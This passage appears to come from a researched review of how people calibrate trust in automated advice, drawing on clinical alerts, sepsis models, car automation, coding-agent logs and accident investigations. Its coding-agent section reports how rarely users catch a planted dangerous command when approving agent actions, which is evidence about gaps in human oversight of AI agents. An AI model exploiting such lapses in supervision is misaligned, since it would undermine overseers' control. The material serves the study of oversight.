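- variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental workload rises
- ratings of workload and of trust, using similar questionnaires for the program and for the written procedures that operators already follow
- the operator's comments during the task and in an interview afterwards.

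Rating the program against the procedures is useful because an operator who rejects one has to rely on the other. The dairy experiments compared trust in a controller with the operator's self-confidence for a similar reason.

The researchers tried the method on one person, who worked through seven problems. In five of them, his trust in the program was about a point lower, on a five-point scale, than his trust in the procedures. This was partly because the program identified locations by number, while operators know them by name, and translating took longer than solving some of the problems himself. It also too often recommended cutting off customers' power, which is a last resort and which he solved every problem without doing.

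Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that the operator distrusted the program even where it helped. In one problem, his solution disrupted the grid less with the program than without it, even though he had used the program first and so had less practice. But in four of the seven problems, his solutions were more disruptive with the program, so his low trust seems justified for an early prototype. Researchers could learn more about calibration with this method if they planted some faulty recommendations and checked whether operators caught them.

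Newer tools may need different measures of trust. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room, offers several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the operator in full control. An operator can't just accept or reject a list of plans, and someone who picks the second plan may have overlooked a better one that the program left out.

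### What paper cases leave out

Most of these professionals judged cases on a screen, with no patient or aircraft at risk. Better recruitment doesn't remove that limit. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) recruited 372 Danish primary care physicians from more than a fifth of the country's clinics, but the physicians still diagnosed written cases.

The mix of cases in these experiments is usually artificial. If a program has the same error rates as the sepsis alert described earlier, 90% of its flags are right in an experiment where half the images show cancer, but only about 4% are right in a screening clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have it. A radiologist who has learned in the clinic to doubt most flags may look too sceptical in the experiment. Wrong advice is also often far more common than in real use. It appeared with 30% of the main test images in Dratsch's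 study and in half the cases for one group in the ChatGPT trial. Frequent errors may make doctors more alert, so they might catch a smaller share of errors at work, where errors are rarer.

Doctors in studies that use invented patients don't risk being sued over their decisions. In practice, the physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* expected to remain responsible for decisions made with the system. Fear of blame could make them check more carefully, but it could also make them follow a recommendation they doubt, because a missed cancer is harder to defend if the system had flagged it.

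*Do as AI say* acknowledges that a web-based test can't easily recreate the conversations in which doctors exchange information and question each other's diagnoses. A colleague who hasn't seen the program's answer might catch an error that a doctor working alone would accept.

Participants in experiments also usually have to give a final answer at once. In practice, an emergency doctor can order another scan, start oxygen and look at the patient again in an hour, so following a wrong suggestion at first doesn't necessarily cause lasting harm. Doctors can also learn from follow-up how reliable a program is, provided someone compares the patient's outcome with the program's suggestion.

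## Records and surveys from systems in use

A hospital's computers record each warning they display and what the doctor did next. Unlike experiments, these logs cover real patients, staff who have used the system for months or years, and errors at their usual rate. But logs rarely include a control group, so they usually can't show what staff would have done without the warning, and they often lack the correct answer.

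### Drug warnings that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn about an allergy, the dose or an interaction with another drug. Doctors override most of these warnings in most hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46% and 96%. Experts who checked samples of the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

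The override rate is a poor measure of how well doctors' trust matches the reliability of warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug interactions in American primary care. Doctors overrode 60% of them, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined 4,120 kidney-related warnings. Doctors overrode 78% of them, and reviewers judged only 29% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If both samples were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 19% of the interaction warnings and 55% of the kidney warnings. The 19% figure is especially rough because its sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often.

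Both studies reviewed only the warnings that doctors overrode, so they could detect underreliance but not overreliance. When a doctor stops a useful drug because of a mistaken warning, the case appears in the log as a success.

A warning recorded as accepted may not have been followed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many physicians changed an order when the warning appeared but later prescribed the same drug again. The researchers reclassified these cases as overrides if the second order came within 48 hours.

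How often doctors follow warnings also varies widely between hospitals. Doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, while those in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a Saudi study, accepted between 71% and 78%. The doctors in the Saudi study may have had better warnings or been less willing to question them.

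According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the warnings that matter. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. Alert fatigue could explain this drop, but patients who trigger many alerts also tend to take many drugs, and their doctors may already have weighed the risks.

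### Two sepsis warning systems

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with patient-record software used across the United States. Its first version, released in 2018, did badly when outside researchers tested it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and 12% of its alerts were right. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

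If missing sepsis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, an alert that is right 12% of the time deserves a response, and a 13% response rate looks far too low. But the alerts may have given staff little new information. The same article reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The article describes these figures as shares of cases, but they are probably the chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that reflected doctors' own suspicions.

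In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Unflagged patients who did not |
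|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 98% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 97% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 99% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 99% |

The new version performed better than the old one everywhere, but an alert from the same product warrants half as much trust in Michigan as in Oregon. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in the Oregon and Michigan systems but not in the others. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

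How often an alert seems right also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But the model rescores patients repeatedly, and counting each score separately gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who sees every alert could reasonably trust the model less than a manager who reads the per-patient figure.

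Johns Hopkins developed a rival to Epic's sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS found 82% of sepsis cases and produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts concerned patients with confirmed sepsis. TREWS alerts were right about three times as often as those from Epic's first version and got far more responses, as would be expected if staff matched their trust to reliability. But TREWS also fitted better into the staff's routine, and entering an evaluation isn't the same as acknowledging an alert.

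The main study of outcomes covered 6,877 patients whose sepsis TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the hospital death rate was about 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly, so faster confirmation may not explain the whole difference. Staff on a quiet ward can answer alerts sooner and also give better care, and clinicians may respond faster to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat.

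*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned clusters of patients to a machine-learning alert or ordinary care. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those receiving ordinary care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Sepsis alerts can therefore help, but a hospital can't judge from these averages how much to trust the system it has bought.

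### Partly automated cars

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car in front, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In a study by Matthias Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 drivers who had never used it drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off by the fifth and never fell much.

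*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) argues from this result that experience should mean the range of situations a driver has met, not the distance covered. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual, but people tend to forget limits they never encounter on the road. After ten drives on one route, a driver's trust can be stable but still inaccurate on a different road.

Trust ratings also don't show whether drivers keep watching the road. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks and filmed them. Drivers using a system that also steered were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, like looking at a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. This may be partly because they had learned which roads the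 system handled well. The films can't show whether they would have taken over in time.

Carmakers try to limit such inattention with driver monitoring. Some systems detect whether the driver is turning the wheel slightly, while others use a camera to follow the eyes or head. In 2024, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the same institute reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month and together received 3,858 attention warnings. About half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within seconds, but as they learned how the reminders worked and when to touch the wheel, they spent more of the time around each one looking away or doing something else. The reminders briefly changed how much drivers relied on the system but gave them no information about where the car was likely to fail.

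### AI agents that write software

AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. The most detailed records of how people supervise them come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the company's own logs from Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

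Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each step and monitor the work as it runs. But the same figures could arise without anyone becoming more watchful. For example, if people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved each action and 21% when they didn't, regardless of experience, a rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of turns would raise the average interruption rate from 5% to 9%. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to continue, so the curve may partly reflect differences between them and people who stopped earlier.

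Users most often interrupted the agent to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The company used its own model to classify these reasons, and the logs don't show how many errors users let through.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, took the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. But a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

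Testing whether people read the requests requires knowing which ones are dangerous, so the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97%, but the testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, and someone protecting their employer's database might read more carefully.

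People seem to delegate some decisions more than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of decisions about what to do and 20% of decisions about how to do it. An instruction from someone with expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so their greater delegation may have been justified. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

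### What people say about trusting AI

Surveys cover people and products that company logs don't. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

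This gap doesn't show that people rely on AI too much. A programmer who distrusts a tool may still use it well by asking it for a draft and testing every line. Someone else may trust AI to translate a menu but not to give medical advice, and so answer "no" when asked whether they trust AI in general. The surveys also can't measure calibration, because they recorded neither how accurate the tools were nor what people used them for.

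In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This resembles automation bias, but skipping a check can be sensible when an error would do too little harm to justify the effort of checking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028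 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The field evidence gives little support for awareness alone as a remedy. None of these records compares overseers who had learned about automation bias with those who hadn't. The Tesla drivers received thousands of reminders to pay attention and became better at responding to them. The earlier trial of doctors trained to spot a language model's errors had no untrained group, so it can't show whether such training helps.

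The article's other requirements are easier to link to the evidence. A nurse who knows that 13% of alerts on their ward are right can decide which to act on, while a general warning about automation bias doesn't help with that decision and could make them dismiss good alerts. A hospital could also test its overseers during normal work by planting a few known errors and intercepting them before they reach a patient. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screeners notice.

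## Accident investigations

After a serious accident, investigators can often find out much more about what people saw and thought than the log of an overridden drug warning records, because they have voice recordings, data tapes and time to question the survivors. We can use their reports to examine what each source indicated at the time, what people could know, whom they relied on and what they could have checked.

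### Two aircraft over Lake Constance

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The night was clear and the crews saw each other, according to RVS Group's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*. The Zurich controller responsible for both planes was working alone at two screens. His phones were not working, and he didn't know that some of his radar and warning systems were offline.

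Both planes carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two planes get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend. The controller noticed the danger with less than a minute left and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. At about the same time, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The German investigators' final report, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), includes a chart of the last minute before the collision. In the Tupolev's cockpit, one person said "it says climb", referring to TCAS, and another said that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, following TCAS, and reported this by radio. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS command to climb faster. The planes collided at 34,890 feet, killing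 all 71 people on board.

Either source could have kept the planes apart if both crews had acted on it:

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs | The planes separate | The planes separate |
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | Both descend towards the same height | The planes separate |

The controller hadn't given the Boeing's crew any instructions, so they had only the TCAS command to follow. For the Tupolev's crew, what the Boeing's crew would do therefore mattered more than which source was usually more accurate. The experiments on conflicting advice don't test this problem, because nobody else's safety depends on which adviser a participant picks. A shared rule solves it by letting each crew predict what the other will do.

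The crews had no clear rule to follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised ambiguous international regulations, which national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently. The BFU directed most of its criticism at Skyguide, which ran the Zurich control centre, over training and safety management.

The danger was already known when the planes collided. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was then preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which describes five events in which crews responded badly to TCAS commands. In the first, the controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS command.

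The International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should follow TCAS over the controller, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on the pilot's website Code7700. But some crews still follow the controller instead. In 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. One crew had started to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum.

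### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Fifty-two minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. An alarm sounded for a second or two, and a small "DR" appeared on the receiver's display, according to Landfall Navigation (1999). The autopilot kept steering, now using the estimated position.

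To guard against a faulty GPS, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, the two positions agreed however far the ship drifted, which disabled the only automatic check. When sources share an origin, their agreement is little evidence that they are correct.

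The ship drifted off course for more than 33 hours, at an average of about half a mile an hour. It ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The officers had time to check their position and several ways of doing it. The ship carried a second receiver that used Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land, and after the grounding it showed the ship's true position. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* explains that a shallow-water alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed two earlier shoals, but someone had left it set to zero instead of three metres. Lookouts reported high red lights, but nobody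 told the captain. One then reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged this but did nothing.

The NTSB gave the watch officers' over-reliance on automation as the probable cause. It also blamed weak international standards for training crews and for designing, installing and testing such systems. The designers of the GPS receiver had intended it to work on its own, and its output didn't indicate in a form the autopilot could use that it had stopped using satellites. The officers may have been right about how accurate the receiver was with a signal, but their trust lacked temporal specificity because they kept trusting it in the same way after the signal was lost.

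### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was pursuing Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The airport, Bandar Abbas, served both civilian and military planes. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's sensors had tracked the plane correctly. The ship's data tapes showed a steady climb and a civilian identification code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. But people in the ship's combat centre reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and later reported that the plane was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar description in the first official account. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation contradicted that account, according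 to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire partly because he relied on his crew's mistaken reports of the machine's correct data. In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) thought that stress may have contributed to the misreading. One accident can't show how much it contributed, and the experiments on pressure described earlier haven't isolated the effect of acute stress either.

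Some checks were possible even in seven minutes. Two height readings taken ten seconds apart would have shown whether the plane was climbing. The crew of another American ship, the USS *Sides*, judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the launch.

The airliner didn't answer repeated radio challenges, and its silence seemed to confirm the threat. But silence is weak evidence of an attack if airliners often miss such calls. For example, if 95% of attackers and 50% of airliners wouldn't answer, silence would less than double the odds of an attack.

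### Patriot batteries and friendly planes

A Patriot battery detects and shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify each object on the radar, and the crew see the results as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots misidentified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery without hurting anyone.

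Crews who doubted an icon had few ways to check it. Friendly planes are supposed to answer a coded radio signal, but the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that identification systems had performed poorly, according to SpaceNews. The batteries also couldn't combine their own radar data with data from other sensors. The board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets.

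More involvement by the crews would have helped only if they had the skills for it. The officers who controlled firing had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of aircraft had faded, according to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements hit friendly planes. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles, which matches the 18% figure if two of 11 engagements hit friendly planes. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

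As with the sepsis alerts, a tiny error rate can produce a figure like this when real threats are rare. Suppose allied planes made 40,000 flights within range, and the system misclassified one in 10,000 as a missile. It would report four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile classifications would be wrong. Waiting for better evidence could be fatal if the missile is real, so better identification would help more than a general warning to be sceptical.

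The Defense Science Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The U.S. Army (2004) later reported changes to the hardware, software and procedures.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, most of them children, while Iranian state media report 182. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk missile. More than four months after the strike, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor published its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026).

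The clearest failure is that the main US intelligence database had an outdated record, which still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images analysed by The Washington Post (2026) show that the school had separate entrances by early 2016. Commercial images showed dividing walls by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018.

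Analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database, according to officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises Bloomberg's September investigation and also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old images that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the images from 2017 and 2018, unless the age is approximate or someone overlooked the signs.

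The role of AI is less clear. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Bloomberg's sources claimed that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Both accounts could be true if staff relied on Maven for a check it wasn't built to do.

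Maven also helped cut the time spent on each proposed target from hours to minutes, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Assessing 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours of staff time at two hours each, but only about 83 hours at five minutes each. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

Other accounts put more of the blame on people. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said human error had caused the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting software had contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that staff had ignored them for "expediency". This fits poorly with the claim that staff were relying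 on the software to warn them. The alerts may have shown only that a record was old. If most old records were still correct, staff may have learned to dismiss such alerts, as many doctors do with drug warnings.

Several important points remain unestablished:

- It isn't publicly known whether an AI model proposed the school as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that the school was one of them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that published reports don't establish that an AI independently decided to attack a school. The head of US Central Command has said that humans kept the final authority over targets.
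- Nobody has shown whether the people who approved this target saw an alert about it or looked at a recent image.
- A slower process without AI might have caught the mistake, but its planners would have started from the same wrong record.

The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle some of these questions. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. In October, officials planned to withhold the report at least until after the November elections, although it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic, still said that the causes had not been named.

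Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It is unknown whether this check would have identified the school.

### Opposite lessons from different cases

| Case | What people relied on | What was wrong | Possible check | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
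| Überlingen | The controller in one plane, TCAS in the other | The instructions conflicted | Almost none | Under a minute |
| *Royal Majesty* | The GPS position | The receiver had lost its signal | Loran-C, water depth, lookouts | More than 33 hours |
| *Vincennes* | Colleagues' reports | The reports contradicted the sensors | Repeated height readings, another ship | About seven minutes |
| Patriot | The computer's classification | Friendly planes looked hostile | Unreliable identification signals | Very little |
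| Minab | A database entry, and possibly Maven to catch errors | The entry was out of date | Recent images, the analysts' notes | Years for the record, minutes for some target work |

Advice to trust automation less, based only on the *Royal Majesty*, could have made things worse over Lake Constance, because the Tupolev's crew needed to follow the machine. The captain of the *Vincennes* would also have done better to rely on the sensors than on his colleagues' account of them.

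The time available affects which remedy can work. A watch officer has time to compare two independent position receivers every hour. A pilot can't investigate a conflict between TCAS and a controller in half a minute, so someone has to decide beforehand which source takes priority. The Minab record could have been corrected at any time after 2019, long before anyone was under time pressure.

### Hindsight and the voyages without accidents

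People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described historical events to people and told some of them an outcome. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the others did, and their view of which details mattered changed too.

"Blue and white water" is an obvious warning to a reader who knows about the shoal, but when the second officer heard it, the ship's instruments showed a position miles from any danger. His failure to check was still a serious mistake, but a fair judgement has to start from what he believed at the time. Investigators could test how obvious a warning was by showing the same displays and reports to other officers without revealing the outcome.

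Case reports also overrepresent failures. Suppose ships make 100,000 voyages, and on 90% of them officers never compare GPS with an independent source. If GPS fails without an alarm on one voyage in 10,000, there will be ten failures, about nine of them on unchecked voyages. If those nine ships run aground, investigators will find each time that officers hadn't checked the GPS, but they won't see the 89,991 unchecked voyages that ended safely.

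The missing check mattered in all nine groundings, but the reports alone aren't enough to judge whether checking is worth its cost. At $7 million per grounding, preventing nine would save $63 million, or about $700 for each of the 90,000 extra checks. That calculation requires knowing how many ships sailed safely and how often GPS failed. EUROCONTROL's bulletin partly avoids this bias toward failures because, besides the five bad responses, it describes two events in which crews followed TCAS accurately and greatly improved safety.

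### What "overtrust" can hide

People whose trust in a source matches its reliability will still follow it some of the times it is wrong. Investigators sometimes infer overtrust from such errors, but accident reports seldom include measurements of how reliable people thought the source was or how reliable it had been.

Calling an accident "overtrust" can also focus attention on the last person in the chain. Better training might have made the ship's officers check Loran-C, but a clearer signal from the GPS receiver would have protected every later crew too, including tired ones. Patriot crews fired because of wrong classifications that their commanders and the manufacturer had years to prevent. In Minab, if the anonymous accounts are right, senior officials had cut the staff who might have reviewed the site and then demanded targets faster.

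Design faults don't excuse every individual decision. Despite the equipment's faults, the second officer could have prevented the *Royal Majesty* from running aground by acting on the lookout's report.

Who investigates may affect where the blame falls. The BFU and the NTSB were separate from the companies they criticised, while Fogarty was a naval officer investigating the navy. The secretary of defense approved his findings with changes and withdrew an administrative censure. The Pentagon is likewise investigating its own strike on Minab. A House defence bill would require it to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of completion. In October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing, so that deadline might not have started.
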